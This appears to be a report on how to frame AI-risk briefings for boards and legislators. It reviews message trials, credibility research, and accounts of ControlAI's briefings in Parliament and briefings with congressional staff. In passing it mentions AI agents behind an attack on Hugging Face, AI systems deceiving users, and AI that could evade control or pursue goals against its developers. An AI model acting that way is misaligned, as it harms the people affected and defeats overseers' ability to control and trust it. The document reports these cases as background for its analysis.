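Once a board accepts that AI can do serious things, the briefer still has to decide what to talk about first, a choice researchers call framing. The staff member with ten minutes could open with fraud, job losses, the attack on Hugging Face, or researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. All four can be accurate, but each would leave the board thinking about a different problem.

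Campaigners have argued for years about whether to lead with extinction, mostly from instinct, because hardly anyone had tested messages about AI. Two teams have now compared extinction with other harms, and in both tests extinction did worst at making members of the public want to act. But wanting to act is different from understanding a risk, and a board may respond differently from the public.

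### A British trial of eleven harms

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published a trial with 3,467 British adults. The lab preregistered the trial, recording its plan in advance so that it could not pick the most striking analysis afterwards. It randomly assigned participants to read about harms from AI, covering eleven in total, and then measured how willing they were to act. On the lab's index of willingness, environmental harm scored highest at 100 and human extinction lowest at 14. Job loss scored 58 and damage to relationships 38.

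The top harm scores exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled the other harms against it. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, and small differences could look large. Suppose 26% of people who read nothing about AI would write to their MP, compared with 27% of those who read about one harm and 30% of those who read about another. The increases of one and four percentage points would become scores of 25 and 100, although the two harms differ by only three people in a hundred.

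By the end of the trial, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing a petition is better evidence of willingness to act than a survey answer, but the figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show which harm persuaded the most people to sign. If the lab divided people evenly, about 300 read about each harm. With groups of that size, the signing rates for two harms would have to differ by about seven percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be chance.

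Reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. This may be because readers can picture how a war could kill large numbers of people, while a general statement about extinction doesn't show how that would happen. Van Erven made a similar criticism of the AI Impacts survey.

The lab designed the research for campaigners. In its proposal on the fundraising website Manifund, it promised them evidence they could use immediately to turn passive concern into participation. The trial therefore ranks harms by how much they move readers to act, not by how well readers understand them afterwards.

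### Ranking messages against each other

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and, from each set, chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative.

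The jobs theme ranked highest, followed by children. Weapons did moderately well, and existential risk had the lowest average. The paper's summary slightly overstates this by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", since it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The forced-choice test only ranked the messages against each other, so a message in last place may still persuade people. Without a control group, the test also can't show whether any of the messages would make anyone act. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can lower the whole theme's average. This happened to mental health, because respondents disliked a message about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best and worst almost equally often.

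Jobs came first in the American results but well behind environmental harm in the British ones. The American test did not include environmental harm and asked people to predict their own behaviour, which may help explain the difference. Another possible reason is that a worry can be widespread without leading people to act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work, although AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue.

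The weak result for extinction is more consistent, but both tests took place before the Hugging Face attack became widely known. Trippenbach and Scala also work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public more engaged with AI risk, and their paper argues for leading with everyday harms.

### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Critics of extinction talk often say it distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. Neuroscience News describes three preregistered experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various risks.

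The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which worried them more. If the headlines had greatly distracted people from present harms, a sample this large would probably have shown it.

But people in a survey can report more worry about one risk without reporting less about another, while foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time for debate. The experiments did not measure how money or time was allocated, so the distraction that critics fear could still affect both. For a briefer, the result removes one reason to avoid any mention of extinction.

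### An evening at Harvard

Of the settings in these studies, the closest to a briefing was a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

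In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven probability bands, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

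| How much they already knew | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little moved up by about 20 points each, or one band in the middle of the scale. Most of the audience, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times.

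These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their average before the talk was already about three times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. No control group answered the questions twice without hearing the talk, so the rise could partly reflect social pressure or an hour spent thinking about the subject. Another 40 people answered beforehand but have no matching answer afterwards. If some of them left because the talk did not convince them, the true average change was smaller. Soares gave the talk and also co-wrote both the book and the study. Nobody asked attendees again weeks later, so the change may not have lasted.

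The pattern by familiarity has at least two explanations. People who knew the subject well had probably heard the arguments already and had little reason to change their minds. They may also have been better at spotting weak arguments. The evidence on experts is limited, since only two of the ten changed their answer.

People who knew only a little also became much more confident, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. An hour with one speaker is a weak basis for confidence on a question that divides specialists. A board that has heard only one talk may also be easy to persuade because its members know little about the subject, and they deserve a talk that includes the counterarguments.

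### Focus groups and the Hugging Face attack

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a script as they heard it. In July, the groups heard an argument that catastrophic risks were credible because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

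For the August groups, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Few participants had heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that what people had dismissed as conjecture in July now seemed real.

This is small, qualitative work. Focus groups are good for learning how people react and what words they use, but not for estimating how many people a message would persuade, and Engagious does not state how many took part. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and dropped an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber, so the account of the attack may not fully explain the reaction. Still, the reaction resembles that of the sceptics in the eight-week adversarial collaboration, who said a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory.

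A speaker who cites the attack in a briefing should mention that the agents were working on security tests. If the incident frightens the audience only because that context is left out, it isn't good evidence.

The July groups also supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so a briefer need not frighten people before making a request. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as government testing of AI systems, than to "more regulation" in general.

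### How much a message usually changes

Researchers have tested climate messages for longer than AI risk messages, and their results give a rough idea of what to expect. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. A four-point shift would win about one extra supporter across three nine-member boards.

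Social Change Lab found effects of a similar size in a later trial about the right to protest. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) gave 3,493 British adults either a text using one of five frames or an unrelated text. They wrote more than 30 texts for each frame so that one unusually good or bad sentence could not decide the result. All five frames improved attitudes to protest rights, but only the frame showing that protest works changed what people did. It led to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP, although it had the smallest effect on attitudes.

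These were short texts that people read alone on a screen, and a live conversation may well have a larger effect. But the claim that the right opening will transform a board's view goes far beyond what experiments usually find.

### Why some frames might work better

One common explanation is that people respond more to harm that could reach them or someone they know. The Society Pages, a sociology website, describes an experiment in which people watched either an abstract video about climate change or one about villages it could destroy. Those who saw the villages were angrier and more willing to act. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* tested 17 exercises on 7,624 people, and the ones that emphasised social relevance increased sharing of news articles the most.

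Making a message personal does not always work. American parents who received a letter written by an AI as if from their future child felt more concern for future generations, but their support for climate policy and their donations did not detectably change. The British ranking is also hard to explain by nearness, since losing a job is at least as close to most people as environmental damage from AI.

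Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that framing AI risk as extinction works poorly partly because reminders of death make people defensive. They concede that nobody has tested this for AI. The theory behind it is also somewhat in doubt, because a group of laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments for *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) and could not reproduce the effect.

**A clear cause** might help by giving people someone to hold responsible. In the trial on protest rights, a frame about companies using the courts against protesters changed attitudes most, mainly by making people angry. But PsyPost's *How does climate-related anger influence public engagement* reports that anger at responsible outsiders had no separate link to any kind of engagement, while anger at human qualities and at people's failure to act was linked to engagement.

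The evidence on **anger and anxiety** is larger but divided. In Social Change Lab's AI trial, people who felt angry were more willing to act, while anxiety made no such difference. The lab had expected anger to matter, and its article for Waging Nonviolence (2025) had listed grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement. Stantcheva, Algan and colleagues also found that anger affects people's views on policy much more than fear does. By contrast, *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* drew on a study of 31,324 American adults in which anxiety and hope also predicted engagement. The exercises that worked best there aroused both negative and positive feelings.

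A study of fear appeals about AI compared three articles on existential risk, one written to arouse fear, one hope and one both. Fear was an important driver of readers' reactions. But the study used only one article of each kind, so other differences between the articles may have affected the results, and the author was reluctant to base firm recommendations on them. Republicans saw more risk than other readers but were less supportive of regulation, so increasing someone's sense of danger may not increase their support for a policy.

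Much of this evidence is correlational, so people who get angry about AI may have been readier to act before they read anything. Even if anger causes action, it is a questionable aim for a boardroom briefing, where people have to weigh one risk against others.

Giving people **something to do** has the best support. The successful frame in the trial on protest rights worked largely by strengthening people's belief that protest can make a difference. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) found that telling some 6,000 people about a major American climate law barely changed their belief that government responds to citizens. Watching a short fictional story about the campaigning behind such a law changed that belief about seven times as much, and raised donations to lobbying organisations by 19%. Neither experiment was about AI, but both fit García Martínez's experience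 in Parliament.

### From the public to a boardroom

None of the experiments on AI messages tested different frames on ministers, legislators or trustees. The participants were mostly members of the public, and the experiments usually measured their willingness to sign a petition or contact a politician. Signing a petition takes a minute and uses no resources, whereas a trustee who funds AI research has to refuse another applicant. The trustee may also have to defend the decision to colleagues who never heard the talk, and having felt angry would be a poor justification.

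A frame that fails to persuade most of the public could still persuade people whose job includes thinking about rare disasters. ControlAI, for example, has won public backing from over a hundred UK parliamentarians while talking openly about extinction. But nobody tried another frame on a comparable group, so we don't know whether it would have done worse.

Public opinion can also reach decision-makers indirectly. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) studied local screenings of a film about climate change and nature loss in Britain. Each extra screening in a constituency was associated with 17% higher odds that its MP would sign the campaign's call in a given week, and five screenings with roughly double the odds. The screenings may have influenced the MPs, but communities that organise screenings probably also write to their MPs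 more often and elect greener ones, so the film is unlikely to explain the whole association.

*UK Compass*, a 2026 survey of 2,774 British adults, found that the public already overwhelmingly favours more active regulation of AI. Campaigners may therefore have less persuading to do than they think, and a minister who knows about this support may need a workable proposal more than another reason to worry.

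The experiments weakly suggest that a real incident is likely to hold attention better than a famous person's warning, that explaining how a disaster could happen works better than just saying "extinction", and that the talk should include something the board can do. The rankings of jobs, children and the environment are much less useful, because they come from people answering a different question.

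### The argument for starting with concrete harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms that people already recognise, because politicians seldom resist a powerful industry over an issue that voters rank low. They think the resulting laws could also reduce larger risks. For instance, a public outcry over chatbots and teenage suicide might lead a government to require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would also help with an AI system that could design a weapon or evade control. They compare this with how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting environmental agenda.

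They admit this might not happen. A government could respond with an age limit for chatbots and consider the matter closed, which would do nothing about more dangerous systems.

Other people start with present harms because these are the harms they care about. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is concerned with the power AI gives technology companies. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* argues that AI has to matter to people as something that affects "people's material lives". On this view, jobs and living conditions are the main subject, not a way to lead people to another one.

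Leading with extinction can also put off possible allies. One participant in an online debate about these strategies thought extinction risk was massively overblown but was seriously worried about smaller harms. They would join a movement about the damage AI is already doing, but not one only about extinction. A trustee with the same opinions might support independent testing of AI systems for other reasons.

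### The reply

The main objection to this approach is that it recruits people for the wrong reason. Someone who joins a campaign because a data centre is using too much local water may leave when the company builds it elsewhere. A board that has just heard about job losses may sensibly fund retraining, which does nothing to prevent loss of control.

Leading with concerns other than extinction may not even recruit many people. A campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, had expected supporters who came for other reasons to accept the extinction argument later. But PauseAI got no response when it shared its material with a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art, and its appeals about copyright attracted little attention. The campaigner now thinks the group should lead with extinction in everything it does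 and use current events to introduce the subject. This is one person's experience, and the failures may be partly due to the particular material, but the evidence comes from real campaigning rather than an online ranking of messages.

It is also misleading for a speaker who thinks extinction is the main danger to talk only about jobs. Board members would be judging a case the speaker considers less important, and if they found out, they would have good reason to distrust the rest of the briefing.

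The two sides need not disagree as much about briefing as they do about campaigning. A protest group has to fit its case on a placard, but a ten-minute briefing is long enough to start with a concrete harm and then explain a more speculative one. The results from Hoes and Gilardi suggest that hearing about catastrophe will not make the board care less about fraud or jobs. The August dial tests used a similar order: present problems, the Hugging Face attack, future risks, and then policies. Nobody has compared that order with others in a controlled trial.

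### Emphasis and misleading selection

Every briefing leaves things out, so omission isn't dishonest in itself. It misleads when the missing information would change what the listener believes or decides. The staff member could ask whether a board member who later learned what was missing would feel misled, or would just have wanted more detail.

A staff member who starts with fraud because the board understands it is choosing what to emphasize, provided they go on to say what the grant is for. If the money would pay for research on loss of control, the board needs to hear that in the meeting, and also that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Describing only fraud and then asking for that grant would mislead the board, even if every sentence about fraud were true.

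A vivid example can also mislead people about how common a harm is. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories of present harm partly because people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. They acknowledge that the story of a teenager's suicide may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are, but consider such stories relevant to raising public attention "regardless of how common they may be". That may suit a campaign, but someone informing a board should give the frequency alongside the story, or say that nobody knows it.

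The same care applies to the benefits that LEAP's experts expect from rapid AI progress, because leaving them out could change a vote on whether to slow AI down.

Speakers can reasonably adapt a talk to its audience as long as the versions are compatible. A security committee will want more on cyberattacks, and an employment committee more on jobs. But a speaker who tells one committee that extinction is the central issue and the other that it is a distraction has misled at least one of them. *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (LSE Impact Blog, 2025) argues from research on climate policy that campaigns can shift opinion with broad appeals and don't need to hide or stress different parts of the message for different people. Speakers can check that the versions are compatible by asking whether they would be comfortable giving each one with the other audience in the room.

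## Who is believed, and what happens in briefings with lawmakers

A board judges the speaker as well as the talk. The staff member has no technical training, so a trustee can reasonably wonder why anyone should believe their claims about a technical subject. Psychologists call a speaker's believability "source credibility" and usually divide it into competence (being in a position to know) and honesty (saying what one knows). The head of an AI company knows a lot about AI but has money at stake, while a sincere charity worker can still misread a paper.

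### What experiments on credibility have found

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students the same articles but attributed them to different sources. For example, they told some students that an article on atomic submarines was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it was from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the share of students who moved towards an article's view exceeded the share who moved away by 23 percentage points when the source was trusted and by 7 points when it was not. Both groups remembered the facts equally well. Four weeks later the difference in opinion had gone, probably because students remembered the arguments better than who had made them. A famous name may therefore help more if lawmakers vote on the day of the briefing than if they vote a month later.

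Credentials also matter less to people who have a stake in the decision. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam. Students who thought it would start the following year responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mainly to whether the proposal came from an expert. A trustee about to vote on a grant is closer to the first group. But students can judge an argument about exams, and a trustee who can't judge one about AI training may still rely on credentials.

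Speakers gain credibility when they argue against their own interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams showed this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), using newspaper interviews with a criminal and a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that courts should have less power, but when he argued that they should have more, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. Self-interest can't explain why a criminal would want more powerful courts, so readers may conclude that he means what he says.

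How an audience responds to a warning about AI depends on what it thinks the speaker has to gain or lose. A trustee who thinks talk of danger hurts AI companies will be impressed by an executive's warning, but one who thinks such talk attracts investors will discount it.

Admitting weaknesses has mixed effects. O'Keefe's review *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) found that messages that raised and answered opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, messages that raised opposing arguments without answering them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones. In Karmarkar and Tormala's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* (2010), which used restaurant reviews, an expert reviewer was more persuasive when the review sounded unsure, and an amateur when it sounded certain.

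That last result might tempt a non-specialist to sound surer than the evidence allows. They can instead be honestly confident about facts they can check, such as what a survey asked, how many people replied and what the median answer was, while openly saying they are unsure what AI will do. No experiment has tested this approach on a board hearing about AI.

### The 2023 extinction statement

Speakers with little standing of their own usually rely on other people's. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez compares two ways to open a briefing. If a campaigner says that AI poses an extinction risk, the parliamentarian asks how, and the campaigner has to prove it alone. If the campaigner instead reads out the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories, the parliamentarian starts recognising names. The signatories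 include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The statement is good evidence against the idea that only outsiders worry about extinction from AI, because people who understand AI very well were willing to rank the danger publicly with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. It also gives no date, explanation or policy, and it is now three and a half years old.

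Descriptions of the 2023 statement often imply that some signatories had already won Nobel Prizes when they signed. ControlAI's campaign text describes the signatories as "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs", and García Martínez's suggested wording refers to Nobel winners making the statement in 2023. Hinton and Hassabis won their prizes in 2024, for work on neural networks and protein structure respectively. A trustee who notices the mistake may start to doubt the rest of the briefing. "Scientists who have since won Nobel Prizes" is accurate.

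### The international report

The 2026 International AI Safety Report is more likely to represent a range of expert opinion because it has about a hundred contributors. A briefer can use it to show a minister that loss of control is a recognised subject of research rather than one group's invention.

The international report's authority extends to its reassuring findings, so a briefer who cites it when discussing loss of control should add that it judged the systems of late 2025 incapable of the extreme scenarios. The report doesn't calculate the chance of catastrophe or recommend specific laws, so a briefer would be wrong to claim that it says we must regulate.

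Politicians sometimes make stronger statements than the report does. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, cited the report's 2025 edition at the Munich Security Conference and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic. It must be avoided at all costs." This shows that a senior minister took the subject seriously, but he was describing how bad the outcome would be without addressing how likely it is.

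### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number had risen to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026), so any figure a speaker cites needs a date.

In the letter, as Willison quotes it, the signatories ask the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. A headline such as "AI workers demand a slowdown" would therefore overstate the request. The signatories, more than a thousand people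 inside the industry, think the world should be able to slow down and can't yet do so reliably. As with the 2023 statement, the signatures don't show what share of employees agree.

The signatories' interests are hard to read. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, so signing appears to go against their interests. But a slowdown that bound every company might also protect the current leaders from competitors. Asking for tools is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

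Some legislators have gone further than the employees. In a letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on pacing immediately. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Legislators may pay particular attention to this letter because it comes from other legislators, though its writers are experts in passing laws, not in AI.

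### Warnings from company leaders

Company leaders have seen unreleased systems and internal test results, so they may know things that outsiders can't check. Some of their warnings follow specific events. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Altman later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", to give society time to prepare. A pause is better evidence of concern than an interview because it delays the company's own work.

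The same leaders say different things to different audiences. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts two statements by Altman. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and other concerns, but not that threat. A briefer who quotes a company leader should say when the leader said it and to whom.

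### Whether the warnings serve the industry

A sceptical trustee may think that the warnings are advertising, or a way to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which fought regulation by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found a better method, which is to talk about future catastrophe so that politicians spend less time on discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms, and so that only the makers of AI seem able to control it.

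Part of Kayser-Bril's evidence is how executives and officials behaved. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Earlier documents from the US government in 2016 and the Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks.

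The executives' conduct is a good reason to distrust them. The claim that their strategy worked is weaker, because one event following another doesn't show that the first caused it. The AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 also counts against the claim that a campaign to escape regulation succeeded, since it placed extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. And in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, talk of catastrophe did not displace the public's concern about present harms.

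If Anyone Builds It argues that an executive's motives don't show how a smart machine would behave, because a company may profit from talking about a danger whether or not the danger is real. The site adds that researchers with no corporate incentive were warning about advanced AI years before these companies existed, and that its authors told Altman and Musk, before they co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish. García Martínez tells parliamentarians that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to criticise their companies.

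A rough calculation with invented percentages shows why these cases count for more than an executive's speech. Suppose a trustee starts out thinking it equally likely that a speaker does or doesn't believe their own warning. If 90% of sincere executives would give the warning, and 60% of insincere ones would give it for commercial reasons, hearing it should raise the trustee's confidence that the speaker is sincere only from 50% to 60%. If 10% of sincere employees would give up a fortune to speak out, but only 1% of insincere ones would, seeing an employee do so should raise that confidence from 50% to 91%. The same reasoning applies to any warning that is expensive to give and doesn't help sell a product.

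Being sincere about AI risk doesn't make someone competent to judge it. LeCun is as distinguished and outspoken as Hinton, and disagrees with him. The site also cites Lina Khan, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15% when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan had no special knowledge of AI, although she also had no AI company to promote.

The staff member can concede most of the charge and still defend the briefing: "You may be right about the companies' motives, so I haven't relied on them. These figures come from a survey of researchers and from outside testers." The staff member can't give that answer after opening the briefing with statements from five chief executives.

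### A 45-minute meeting in Parliament

ControlAI's two accounts are the most detailed public description of how briefings on AI risk go. In both, a campaigner describes the campaign's own work, so they are better evidence of what happened in the briefings than of why the approach worked.

García Martínez started with no contacts in Parliament. Approaching only parliamentarians known to be interested in AI was slow, but cold emails to the others worked better than expected. Many recipients replied only after several reminders, and some thanked García Martínez for persisting. MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend most of their time on constituents' problems, so few offices have anyone free to study AI. Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians in the first 70 or so meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks.

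Before each meeting, García Martínez looked up what the parliamentarian had said about AI in Hansard, the official record of debates, and what other campaigns they had joined. Two people from ControlAI usually attended. They opened with the 2023 statement, then explained how developers train AI, which García Martínez shortens to "AI is grown, not built". Parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to do so. The slogan is useful because a parliamentarian who supports a campaign will have to explain it later without help.

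The briefers then compared AI with other dangerous industries. They argued that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety first, just as engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load and drug companies must complete trials before they sell a medicine. The argument fails if AI is too unlike bridges and drugs. Engineers know how to test a bridge, but nobody has an agreed test for whether a very capable AI system will stay under control. ControlAI sees this as a reason to stop building such systems, while an opponent would conclude that the proposed safety standard is effectively a ban.

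García Martínez brought recent newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI had commissioned the poll as a partner, and a briefer who quotes it should say so.

### Objections in the room

Parliamentarians rarely said outright that they disagreed. Often an unstated assumption blocked the conversation, and García Martínez had to ask questions to find it. The replies in this table come from the first account, and each has a weakness a briefer should know about.

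| Objection | ControlAI's reply | Weakness of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A company's board would stop anything too dangerous | Boards do not always prevent harm | Some do, so this shows only that boards are not enough |
| AI would have to be conscious or evil to plot against its makers | A system could work out that its developer's plan conflicts with its own goal | Sceptics doubt that AI will have goals of that kind |
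| ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones" | Recent tests have found AI behaving in worrying ways | A test shows what can happen, not how often it does |
| Governments couldn't control social media, so they won't control this | Nobody can uninvent a technology, so they should act before its release | A pessimist can accept this and still expect failure |

When discussing trust, García Martínez distinguishes competence from confidence. People try to influence parliamentarians all day, and many of them sound sure of themselves. Speakers show competence by knowing the details, saying how certain they are, and admitting "this isn't my area of expertise" when a question goes beyond what they know. This advice comes from experience, and it is consistent with the restaurant experiment only if the listener already thinks the speaker knows the subject.

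García Martínez expected Conservative and Labour parliamentarians to need different approaches, but their backgrounds made more difference than their parties. A parliamentarian who had worked on environmental treaties, or had a child in the technology industry, asked different questions from one who had not. ControlAI gave everyone the same message, partly because colleagues tell each other what they have heard.

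### The request, the follow-up and the mistakes

Each meeting ended with a request to support a public statement and a question about which colleague to see next. About one in three of the first group agreed to support the statement. García Martínez measures success by that support, because parliamentarians are polite and will praise a meeting that changed nothing.

The statement is milder than descriptions of it suggest. Its first sentence reports that experts have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The signatories then praise specialised AI, warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A parliamentarian who wants regulation for other reasons could sign it without having a view on how likely extinction is.

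Staff and MPs who saw the draft wrongly predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", so García Martínez now asks how many people support a piece of advice before acting on it. Other lessons came from small mistakes. Frantic note-taking made one parliamentarian uneasy, perhaps because the remark was not meant to be shared. Another time, García Martínez was worried about time and turned down an MP's offer of coffee. A colleague accepted, and later explained that people who rush through their talking points seem to be selling something.

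The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Support then grew steadily to about 40 or 50, and faster after that, as supporters introduced colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted taking part. This helps a campaign, but it makes the later signatures weaker evidence. The hundredth parliamentarian may have signed because the first fifty had, so Goldman's warning about followers applies.

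### Fifty to seventy meetings in Congress

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil held 50 to 70 meetings with the staff of US legislators while working with the Center for AI Safety. Writing as Orpheus in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Wasil describes emailing offices and meeting mostly junior and mid-level policy staff. They were busy and curious, and few of them laughed at the idea of extinction, but they lacked basic information, such as what a language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones.

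Wasil usually began by asking whether the staffer had questions, but most preferred to hear the presentation first. Afterwards they asked about extinction, deepfakes, and how to regulate without holding back innovation or losing to China. Wasil listed loss of control among other dangers and seldom made it the main point, a choice that is questioned later in the dialogue.

Staff who were worried mostly did nothing about it. Many were glad that somebody was working on the problem but did not expect their own member of Congress to work on it. About one office in ten was considering legislation. Wasil counted roughly four people (6–8% of the meetings) who both cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill. Wasil thought most of the trip's value came from finding them.

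Many staffers asked for a short draft of the proposed law, which Wasil didn't have. Wasil had helped write a policy paper of more than 20 pages, and concluded that a much shorter one would have been better. Halfway through the trip, Wasil started bringing a one-page printed summary of the organisation and its ideas, and planned to bring draft legislation and business cards next time.

Knowing the existing law also matters. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, Serena Booth, a computer scientist who advised a US Senate committee, warns that people wrongly believe AI is unregulated. Since 1974, for example, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse a loan, and this applies even when a computer makes the assessment. A briefer who tells a banking committee that "there are no rules for AI" will lose credibility with the people who know the most. Booth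 also makes proposals precise enough to act on, such as letting the agency that oversees mortgage finance examine the technology companies that supply its lenders.

### Testing the claim that ControlAI's method works

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 of them in Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI, compared the campaign with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. By their count, ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with around three staff working on Parliament, or 31 per staff member.

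Those figures depend on which months and staff are counted. The assessment counts sixteen months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests for support to September 2024. Counting from then gives 75 parliamentarians a year. The assessment also leaves out most of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees. Including them all gives 6 to 10 parliamentarians per employee per year, compared with 15 to 22 for the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership. Zero Hour, a climate campaign with one or two people working on Parliament, recruited 22 to 45 for each of them, so ControlAI's 31 isn't clearly better.

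The briefings may also account for fewer of the signatures than the total implies. According to the assessment, 48.5% of parliamentarians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI held just over 160 meetings, which suggests about 80 signatures at most. The other 45 or so would have come by email, before a meeting or through colleagues. Some of these signatories may have signed because the briefings had made the subject respectable, but nobody has measured that.

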